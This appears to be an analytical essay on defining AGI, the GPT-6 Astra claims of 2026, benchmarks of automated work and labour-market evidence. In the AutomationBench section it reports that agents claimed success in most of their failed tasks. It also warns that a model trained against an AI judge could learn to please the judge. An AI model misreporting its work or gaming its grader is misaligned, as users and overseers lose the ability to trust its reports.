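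The definition is a set of task descriptions, not a fixed file of questions. Graders use the best tests available and rephrase questions to catch models that have memorised answers. This makes it harder for a developer to train for the score, but two graders may reach different totals. In 2025, models most obviously lacked the ability to store new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues describe long prompts and external search as "capability contortions", workarounds that hide this weakness. They recommend publishing the full profile of scores with the total, because a system could score 90% overall but 0% on storing memories, which would be a form of amnesia.

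### Ten tasks and a wager

Gary Marcus, who signed that definition, had already agreed to a different test. On 30 December 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, a bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by then. Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if it can, and Brundage will give $20,000 to one of Marcus's choice if it can't. They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

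The tasks are:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it
- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
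- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries good enough for a Nobel Prize
- turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

The books, screenplays and discoveries must be produced with little or no human help. An agreed panel of judges decides, and may assume a budget of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks for each task. Some tailoring is allowed, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

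Marcus and Brundage say that ordinary adults could manage four of the tasks, that two need an expert and that four push the limits of the most proficient people. A system that did all the ordinary and expert tasks would still need two from the hardest group to reach the required eight. Few people could do that. As a reader pointed out in the comments under the bet, this is well beyond a well-educated adult, so a loss for Brundage would not show that AI had failed to reach human-level generality. The bet's main strength is that its terms were public twenty months before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra.

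### What a total leaves out

An average lets a strength in one ability make up for a weakness in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, gives the case of a system that gets 90% for speed and so adds 9 points to its total, although it can't retain anything between sessions. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes an average that penalises unevenness. For *n* scores *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>*n*</sub> it is

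((*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>*p*</sup>) / *n*)<sup>1/*p*</sup>

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down further. Two abilities scored at 100 and 25 average 62.5 at *p* = 1, 50 as *p* approaches 0 (the geometric mean) and 40 at *p* = −1. Two scores of 60 average 60 whatever the value of *p*. Fourati takes the mean of the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24%. The 58% is one point higher than the figure in the published definition.

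GPT-5's zero for storing memories causes most of the drop. A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. The 16% means little because it depends heavily on the number chosen, though the 24% depends on it much less. Treating every ability as essential has a bigger problem. A blind person would score close to zero for visual processing, and the strict versions of the formula would then give them almost no general intelligence. Someone deciding what work to hand over does need to know how uneven a system's abilities are, but the profile shows this better than any single number.

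Two systems can also have the same average score and fail on very different tasks. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compares a system that fails only the hardest tasks with one that fails only trivial ones. An employer can plan around the first, but somebody has to check everything the second does. The paper proposes plotting success against difficulty, where a general system would show steady success on easier tasks followed by a clean decline.

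Each framework also compares the machine with a different kind of person. DeepMind's levels use the median person skilled at each task. Hendrycks and colleagues use someone who has mastered all ten abilities, which they accept is more than having a college degree, and Marcus and Brundage include Pulitzer and Nobel winners. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, since people differ and every person fails at some tasks that are trivial for machines. A score also depends on how often each kind of task comes up. A model that fails only when a task requires remembering last week's work would succeed 95% of the time if 5% of tasks required it, but 60% of the time if 40% did. Majumdar concludes that a claim of AGI with no stated tasks, performance measure and budget is undefined, not false. Most announcements fit that description. Some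 comparisons are still meaningful, because a system that did well under any reasonable choice of tasks would be general for practical purposes.

A single score makes most sense if the abilities it covers rise and fall together. In people they largely do. Someone who does well on one kind of mental test tends to do well on others, and one underlying factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for such a factor in language models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. On five benchmarks taken by 19 models, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation. On a set of four, that share peaked at 92% for models from 2023 to early 2024 and fell to 64% for those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. A second factor seemed to be emerging, separating models that search deeply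 for an answer from those that recall a lot.

The high early figure is weaker evidence of a common ability than it looks. Later models beat earlier ones at nearly everything, so all the scores rise together whether or not such an ability exists. The models also share much of their training text, and developers aim at the same benchmarks. The fall is even less certain, because the 64% comes from only four models. Still, the fall gives no reason to assume that one number will describe future models well. Dhar and colleagues add that a system can be general without having one underlying intelligence, so even a clear split into two factors would not refute a claim of generality.

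### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" and told them that people would one day say AGI had been created, adding, "I think it might be about this model". Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that OpenAI's official account did not use the term, that Brockman relied on OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", and that Huang gave no definition.

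OpenAI's leaders had given different answers about AGI within ten days. Huxiu reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, told *TIME* the company was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, while Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said it was 80% of the way there. When a reporter asked Brockman whether he was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the word no longer affected the company's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission or spiritual concept.

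Huang had made the claim before. Fortune's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026) reported it in March. TechSpot reports that he cited the success of OpenClaw, an agent program, and suggested that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. On an earnings call shortly before the Astra launch, he called the milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. AGI for certain tasks is not general, so that version of the claim concedes the point in dispute. Nvidia had also invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and Huang's post promised 400,000 more Nvidia chips. Fortune reported that Marcus asked whether this gave Huang a financial incentive. It did, but that doesn't change the evidence on Astra.

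On 10 September the AGI Society, which runs the field's conference and journal, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It noted that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and then compared Astra's public results with tests that researchers had proposed since Turing. These include the Nilsson employment test, which asks whether machines can do the jobs people are paid for, and the Wozniak coffee test, which requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Many of the tests had no Astra result. For the Turing test and the Lovelace test, which asks whether a machine can create something its designers can't explain, the society could cite only results from earlier GPT models.

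The society found that Astra did well on recent benchmarks, scoring 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores don't show that Astra is better at mathematics than at office work, because the benchmarks differ in difficulty and have no common human scale. The society also questioned how to assign credit. In the same week, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and checked it, so crediting Astra with the proof as well as the benchmark scores would treat a collection of OpenAI's systems as one.

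### The replies

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus's accurate criticism that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he was very confident people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Such a failure would count against Astra under the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires every ability, but not under DeepMind's levels, which require only most tasks. Walsh also noted that ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar games on which Astra had done well, covers only one part of intelligence.

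Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney responded to OpenAI's phrase "smarter than humans" by asking which humans, at what, and with which tools and memory. She does not believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by. By that argument, no one could conclude that Astra has fallen short of AGI either.

Goertzel told Musser that Astra did nothing for him that he could not have done himself, only faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. This is an odd reason to refuse the label. A machine that could do everything Goertzel can would easily match a well-educated adult, so his complaint matters only if the standard includes originality. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objected on grounds of efficiency. He thought a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason better.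 This standard is close to Chollet's, and a system could be useful across most human work without meeting it.

Forrester, a research and consulting firm, agreed with Huang that AGI had arrived but called it "barely competent". Its criteria, published in August 2025, required software to learn new skills, collaborate and build its own tools. Forrester said Astra met the tool-building requirement because it wrote its own software libraries during ARC-AGI-3 games. The firm considered Astra's learning only just sufficient, since that learning ends with the session, and called collaboration the weakest of the three.

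Forrester deserves credit for writing its criteria down beforehand, but its verdict has two problems. ARC Prize explains that Astra wrote those libraries in a separate setup where it could run code, not in the runs that produced its headline scores. And Forrester's first stage of AGI requires a system to act effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision". A system could do that without being general in the sense Legg and Goertzel meant.

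### The verdicts on Astra

Before Astra existed, Aguilera Briones did a similar exercise, testing the claim that the systems of the time were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the definition that counts performance on tasks supported the claim. DeepMind's levels, the ten-ability score and Chollet's learning efficiency did not, and there was too little data to judge it by definitions that measure economic work. He chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so the details are open to dispute, but he showed how much the result depends on words such as "many", "most" and "all". The public evidence on Astra gives similarly mixed results.

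| Framework | What Astra would need | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Generality without a level | An open-ended range of requests | AGI, as chatbots were in 2023 |
| DeepMind's levels | The median skilled adult's performance on most cognitive tasks | At least Emerging; Competent not shown |
| Ten-ability score | Full marks on all ten abilities | Not AGI unless it can store new memories |
| Ten-task bet | Eight tasks, as judged by a panel | Not shown; open until the end of 2027 |
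| ARC Prize's definition | Learning any human skill as efficiently as a person | Met in small games, untested for most skills |
| Forrester's four stages | Learning, collaboration and tool-building | First stage met, narrowly |

The DeepMind verdict is the closest. Astra clearly beats the median skilled adult at many tasks, including very hard mathematics, and the June judgement that models were "not yet general enough" came before its release. Moving Astra up a level would require testing it and skilled people on the same broad sample of cognitive tasks, chosen in advance.

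On the ten-ability score, a model that scores zero on storing memories can't get above 90%, even with full marks on everything else. Astra can write notes to a file and read them later, and a generous grader might accept this when checking whether it remembers yesterday's conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call it a workaround, since they want a system to absorb experience and suggest a module that keeps adjusting the system's weights. For a buyer, the narrower practical question is whether the notes still make the system follow a correction a month after someone gave it.

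Among the tasks in the bet, Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof suggests that it can put proofs into checkable form. Its ARC-AGI-3 results are encouraging for the video-game task, although small grid games are far simpler than most video games. The judges would still need evidence on films, novels, obituaries and legal briefs, and at least two successes in the hardest group.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November strengthens the case for the scientific-discovery task, which looked like one of the least attainable when Marcus and Brundage proposed it. But a different company's model produced the proof with a mathematician, and the bet allows little or no human involvement. The gap that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan saw between checkable and open-ended tasks also counts against the Competent level, because much skilled work is open-ended.

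The ten-ability score has not kept up with newer models. In August, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, also used the 2025 figures. The task descriptions are public and people can do the grading by hand, so a small team could produce a profile of Astra, scoring its memory separately with and without its notes.

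## Measuring how much work is done without people

OpenAI defines AGI by how much economically valuable work machines can do, and Aguilera Briones found too little data to judge the models of 2024 and 2025 by such definitions. There is much more data now, which critics who prefer the word "automation" also need. Researchers have measured single software tasks, whole freelance projects, conversations with chatbots and company accounts. AI's progress is easy to see in the software tasks but much harder to see in company accounts.

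### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A bookkeeper at a small firm enters invoices, chases late payers, answers the owner's questions and prepares the accounts for the tax office. A machine takes over one of these tasks when it does the work well enough and costs less than the person, even after counting the time someone spends checking the result.

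If invoices take up 16 hours of a bookkeeper's 40-hour week and software cuts that to two hours of checking, the software has automated 35% of the week. The firm may respond by paying for fewer hours, or the bookkeeper may spend the 14 spare hours collecting debts faster. New tasks may appear, such as working out why the software keeps filing one supplier under the wrong heading. So we can't work out from the 35% how many bookkeepers will lose their jobs. The number of bookkeepers could even rise if cheaper bookkeeping attracts small businesses that used to manage without it. The economist James Bessen found that cash machines in the United States reduced the number of tellers each bank branch needed, but banks opened more branches, and the total number of tellers kept growing for years.

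The task model also gives a quick estimate of the gain to the whole economy, which is the share of economic activity that machines can profitably take over, multiplied by the average saving on it. Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), put the share at about 4.6% and the saving at about 14%, for a gain of roughly 0.66% over ten years. He then lowered this to 0.53%, or about 0.05% a year, because some of the tasks are hard for a model to learn. Hanna cited this lower estimate. The method is reasonable, but his inputs came from studies of early chatbots. If the share were five times as large and the saving twice as large, the gain would be ten times as large.

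### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. As Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, give the same tasks to a model, and estimate how its chance of success changes with the length of the task. METR fits a curve of this form, where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time a person needs:

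*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h* / *t*)<sup>*β*</sup>

The left side is the odds of success. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are even, so *h* is the model's time horizon at 50% success. *β* sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of 27 hours has an even chance of finishing a task that takes a skilled person 27 hours, but the model itself may need far less time.

The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that pace, the best models would have reached about six hours by November 2026. Instead, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. The comparison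 is loose because METR keeps adding harder tasks. For example, a January revision described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis without assuming that METR knew exactly how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too high or too low, so a horizon of 27 hours might be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62.

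Few employers would accept work that is wrong half the time, so METR also calculates horizons at 80% success. In the 2025 paper, these were about five times shorter than the horizons at 50%. The gap is larger for GPT-6 Astra, whose horizon falls from 12 hours at 50% to 70 minutes at 80%, according to Huxiu. Those figures imply a *β* of about 0.6. Extending the same curve gives roughly 18 minutes at 90% success and 5 minutes at 95%, although it may be inaccurate for such short tasks because it was fitted mostly to longer ones.

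How reliable an employer needs a model to be depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a programmer can tell in ten minutes whether a repair worked, and a model has a 50% chance of completing a repair that would take the programmer 12 hours. The model needs two attempts on average, if a failure doesn't make the next attempt more likely to fail, so the programmer spends 20 minutes checking instead of 12 hours on the repair. A lawyer who has to reread every case behind a legal opinion may spend as long checking it as writing it, so a model that is right half the time may save the lawyer no time. This is one reason programmers have gained more from these models than lawyers have.

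METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its human times reflect how long a new hire or contractor would take, and someone who already knows the project would finish sooner. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. METR's November update also included work that calls for judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

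Some critics think the horizons are far too high for ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons he inferred from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, his benchmark estimate for September was 26.7 hours. He calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the companies' own horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes.

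The gap is this large in large part because of his 26.7 hours, which is extrapolated from an index of many benchmarks. OpenAI's 12 minutes is only about six times shorter than the 70 minutes Huxiu gives for Astra. Some requests inside a company may also be impossible for anyone. If a fifth of them were, no model could reach 80% at any task length. A gap of several times is still believable, because real requests are vaguer than test tasks, and the 2025 paper already found that models did much worse on messier work.

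### Small errors in long jobs

A job with many steps can fail even when each step is reliable. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and a single mistake ruins the job, the chance of getting all twenty steps right is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, about 36%. To finish all twenty steps correctly 95% of the time, it would need to get each one right about 99.7% of the time.

This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody corrects them. If the agent or a colleague corrected half of the mistakes, each step would succeed 97.5% of the time and the whole job about 60% of the time. So an agent that notices its own mistakes can be much more useful than a slightly more accurate one that doesn't. The testing firm Signal65 reports that the best model it has measured completes 98.6% of single jobs but about 90% of five-step workflows for an IT professional. Multiplying 98.6% by itself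 five times gives 93%, and the steps in which the model has to look things up account for the remaining drop to 90%.

AutomationBench, a test from the software company Zapier, shows how such errors arise in office work. Each task requires an agent to work across several business programs, find out how to operate them and follow company policy (Shepard and Salimans, *AutomationBench*, 2026). In one example on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, a message tells the agent that the company has closed a deal with Meridian Corp, and asks it to record the win and notify the right team. The customer database contains three deals with companies whose names begin with "Meridian". One spreadsheet has an old exchange rate and a new one, another lists the customer as both "Mid-Market" and "Enterprise", and the rule about whom to notify is in an email. The agent has to convert €120,000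 into $156,000, write to the executive team, and alert the support team because the customer's parent company has an open critical complaint.

A program then checks six points in the records and emails, and the agent fails the task if it gets any of them wrong. An agent that got each point right 90% of the time would pass 53% of such tasks. The best scores in December's results range from 43% in human resources to 68% in marketing and operations.

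The agents often didn't notice their mistakes, or at least didn't mention them. In an analysis of somewhat older models, Anthropic's Opus reported that the task was done in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Google's Gemini in 91%.

### Tests on paid work

Three other tests use work that professionals do for money.

| Test | Work | How the researchers mark it | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
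| GDPval | Documents, spreadsheets and presentations from 44 occupations | Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which | Equal or better in about 74% of comparisons |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | Reviewers decide whether a client would accept the AI's work | 41.3%, Claude Fable 5.2 |
| AutomationBench | Office workflows in simulated companies | A program checks the final records | 43% to 68%, depending on the department |
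| Agents' Last Exam | 122 specialist computer tasks | A program checks the result against a hidden answer | 45.9%, Gemini 4 Carbon |

OpenAI introduced the GDPval benchmark in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025). According to Epoch AI, GDPval covers the five highest-earning mostly digital occupations in each of the largest sectors of the US economy. The Decoder reported that in the first results, experts rated the AI's work as equal to or better than human work in about half of the 220 published tasks. The best model later reached about 74%.

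GDPval has become hard to interpret since then. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the latest ranking, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, with 1866 points. The points are an Elo rating, as in chess, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1600. The 266-point lead means graders should prefer Opus 5.5 in about 82% of comparisons with the DeepSeek model. Because the scale isn't anchored to human performance, the rating can't be read as the share of work a model does at a professional level.

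The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, is harder for the models because its projects are whole commissions. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the researchers collected the projects from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The median completion time was 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and another a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care firm. Three reviewers compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

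When the test came out in late 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects (6 of 240). By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% (38 projects), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Anthropic published a score of 41.3% (about 99 projects) for Fable 5.2, against 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, reports these scores and warns that they do not mean AI will remove 41.3% of jobs. The test leaves out physical work, projects that take a long time to evaluate, and work that involves dealing directly with the client, which is a large part of many jobs.

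Some of the rise came from better software around the models. By July the researchers were giving each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised its work until it improved or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, close to the $200 that the median client paid a person, though many projects probably cost less than $150.

These results also show limits to what time horizons can predict. The models did no worse on projects that had taken the freelancers longer, and sometimes did slightly better. They failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some long ones in minutes. The Center for AI Safety concluded that time horizons suit programming but not this kind of work.

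The center also tried to replace the human reviewers with an AI judge. After the researchers adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on older models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. On a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude, which a judge that can't operate the 3D software will miss. Until AI judges improve, developers can't safely use their verdicts as a training reward for this kind of work, because a model would learn to produce attractive pictures instead of good designs.

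Agents' Last Exam uses tasks with answers that a program can check, such as laying out a circuit board or finding the cause of a broken payment system. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the leading model completes 45.9% of the tasks but scores 77.4% when partly correct work counts. The models often complete most of a task and leave a person to finish it. The test leans toward technical fields, with 19 tasks each in computing, business and health but only two in law.

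All four tests give the system a clear assignment, but deciding what the assignment should be is often the harder part of a job. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) therefore argues that even high scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would not show that AI could replace a digital profession from end to end. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Brand and Burnham's organisation later tried six models on real tasks from its own office, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. When an AI in San Francisco ran a small shop by itself, it fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave carelessly and lost $62,000 in four months, according to Huxiu.

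Critics can fairly point out that AI still fails most whole projects a client would pay for, and that someone has to find the failures. Those who see a step toward general intelligence can point to a single model that designs rings, animates advertisements and draws floor plans, and to a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. But the 41.3% covers only short, well-described projects, so it can't support OpenAI's claim about most economically valuable work.

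### What people hand over to a chatbot

Anthropic sorts conversations with its chatbot, Claude, into automation, where the user hands over a task and takes the result, and augmentation, where the user works through the task with the model, learns from it or asks it to check something. In its *Economic Index* report of September 2025, 49% of conversations were automation and 47% were augmentation. The share in which users gave an instruction and left the model to complete the task had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months. Among businesses that had built Claude into their own software, automation made up 77% of use.

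OpenAI researchers sorted ChatGPT messages differently in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). About 49% asked for information or advice, and 40% asked for a piece of work, such as a draft or some code. Both sets of figures are more than a year old, and agents that work for days have spread since then.

The shares are also a poor measure of how much work AI does, because a request for a birthday poem and a two-day software project can each count as one conversation. Some tasks that users hand over also don't replace a person's work. Someone who gets a chatbot to write a small program for sorting holiday photos would probably never have hired a programmer to do it.

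When people keep control of the work, the useful measure is how much AI speeds them up. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to make a training program run faster, randomly assigning them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group reached the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on one programming task whose result could be timed, so it is weak evidence of how much a newer model would help a teacher or a manager.

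The difference between automating tasks and assisting with them may matter for jobs. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) found that employment trends in an occupation were related to how much people there used AI to automate tasks, but not to how much they used it for help. The task model predicts this pattern, but it could also arise if companies that were already cutting staff were quicker to automate their work.

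### Young workers and freelancers

The most debated finding on employment comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, who reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The 19% is a gap between groups, and they found no widespread loss of jobs.

A gap like this can exist in a healthy labour market. Early-career workers made up 7.4% of employment in the Stanford lab's sample in late 2022. Even if all of them had worked in the most exposed occupations, a 19% shortfall would be about 1.4% of total employment, and the real figure must be much smaller. *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026) reports that the US unemployment rate fell to 4.03% in November. That is good evidence against claims that AI has already caused mass unemployment, but it is no evidence against the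 Stanford finding, because the gap is so small a share of total employment.

Studies from other countries give the Stanford result mixed support. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure. That suggests an ordinary slowdown, which tends to hit young people first. A slowdown is a less likely explanation for the Stanford result, because one that affected all occupations equally would not open a gap between them. But software and other exposed industries had hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, so some of the gap may be unrelated to AI.

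Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to add staff. But growing companies tend to buy new tools, so the survey doesn't show that AI caused the hiring.

AI should affect freelance work sooner than permanent employment, since a client can stop buying without dismissing anyone. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand fell by about 7% in the most exposed categories. Freelancers' education, work history and client ratings also became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while their hourly rate became more useful. If a chatbot can bring a mediocre writer up to a decent standard, clients have less reason to pay extra for a good one. This fits Hanna's expectation that AI will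 make jobs worse more often than it removes them.

*Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI and Upwork, was more positive. It found that demand was shifting, and that projects involving AI had larger budgets and took more hours. Both companies benefit from that conclusion, but it doesn't contradict the UCLA finding. Under the task model, AI can reduce demand for old work, such as routine writing, while creating new work in setting up and supervising AI. Whether a freelancer gains depends on whether they can move from the old work to the new.

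### Company returns

If AI did a great deal of work more cheaply, company accounts should eventually show it. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, looked for such evidence in October 2026. According to Orrell (2026), in *The Daily Scrape*, he found that revenue per worker and profit margins had risen at the seven largest technology companies but stayed flat at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500. He also found that productivity growth had not accelerated across the economy, after adjusting for how intensively firms used their workers and machines. He argues that many firms treat AI as an expense rather than a new source of revenue.

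One reply is that profit margins are the wrong measure. If every law firm drafts contracts in half the time, competition may force them to cut their fees, and the benefit goes to clients. Revenue per lawyer could then stay flat while each lawyer handles more contracts. This answers Slok's point about margins but not his point about productivity, because economists adjust productivity statistics for price changes, though imperfectly for services.

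Another reply is Brynjolfsson's argument that firms get little from a new general-purpose technology until they have reorganised their work around it, and that the cost of reorganising can make productivity look worse at first. This happened when factories adopted electricity. The argument is plausible, but people could use it to excuse disappointing results for decades, so anyone who makes it should give a date by which they expect the gains to appear.

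Business surveys are more encouraging than the accounts. S&P Global's *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (2026) reports "persistent productivity gains". In an international survey that Orrell describes, 78% of firms used AI. Executives estimated that it had added 0.2 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over the past three years, and expected it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three. They reported almost no net effect on employment.

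An extra 0.2 points a year adds up to about 0.6% over three years, roughly what Acemoglu expected over ten. The measures differ slightly, and executives who have paid for a tool may overrate it, but the estimate is still a reason to doubt his forecast. A gain of 0.2 points a year is much too small to show up clearly in national statistics, which vary by more than that from year to year. Slok's failure to find an acceleration is therefore compatible with the executives' reports.

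The critics can fairly conclude that AI had not paid off for most large companies by autumn 2026, and that a technology company's profits are poor evidence that its customers are gaining. The first conclusion applies to the tools those companies had been using. Fable 5.2, which doubled the score of Anthropic's previous best public model on freelance projects, came out on 9 November, two weeks after Slok's finding appeared in Orrell's newsletter.

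## Setting the bar for a transformative event

An extra 0.2 percentage points of productivity growth a year is worth having, but few people would compare it with the industrial revolution. Many would still call AI transformative because their own office now depends on it. People may agree about what AI has done but disagree about how large a change must be to count as transformative.

### Four bars, from lowest to highest

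Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, noticed that writers used "transformative" for changes of very different sizes, and proposed three levels. At every level the change has to be practically irreversible, meaning that even a determined, well-equipped group could not undo it. Nuclear weapons irreversibly changed relations between great powers, because governments cannot forget how to build them. Irreversibility alone is a low bar, since the QWERTY keyboard layout has also lasted for well over a century, so the levels also depend on how many parts of life the change reaches and how extreme it is. The table adds a stricter bar from a 2021 report on whether AI could cause "explosive" economic growth, by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy.

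| Bar | What has to change | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | One field, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative AI | Most important parts of life, typically with a broad rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | The basic measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |
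| Explosive growth | World output, growing by about 30% a year | None |

Most writers on AI risk use "transformative AI" to mean change on the scale of the industrial revolution, though two people can use the term for changes that differ enormously in size. These writers follow Holden Karnofsky, who wrote *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) while working out how much of Open Philanthropy's money should go to the risks of AI. He wanted a term for AI's effect on the world that left aside whether a machine resembles a human mind. He set the bar at a change "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution.

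Karnofsky admitted that this left a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition. AI would count if it met any one of these descriptions:

- AI systems could do everything human scientists do, without help, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of a transition on that scale.
- AI systems could do, unaided and at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages.
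- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, became the main driver of such a transition.

The descriptions of scientists and jobs concern what AI could do, so the world could meet the one about jobs even if governments banned AI from every workplace and everyone kept their job. Fixing the date at 2016 is also useful, because people move to new tasks when machines take over old ones, and a bar that counted the new tasks would keep rising.

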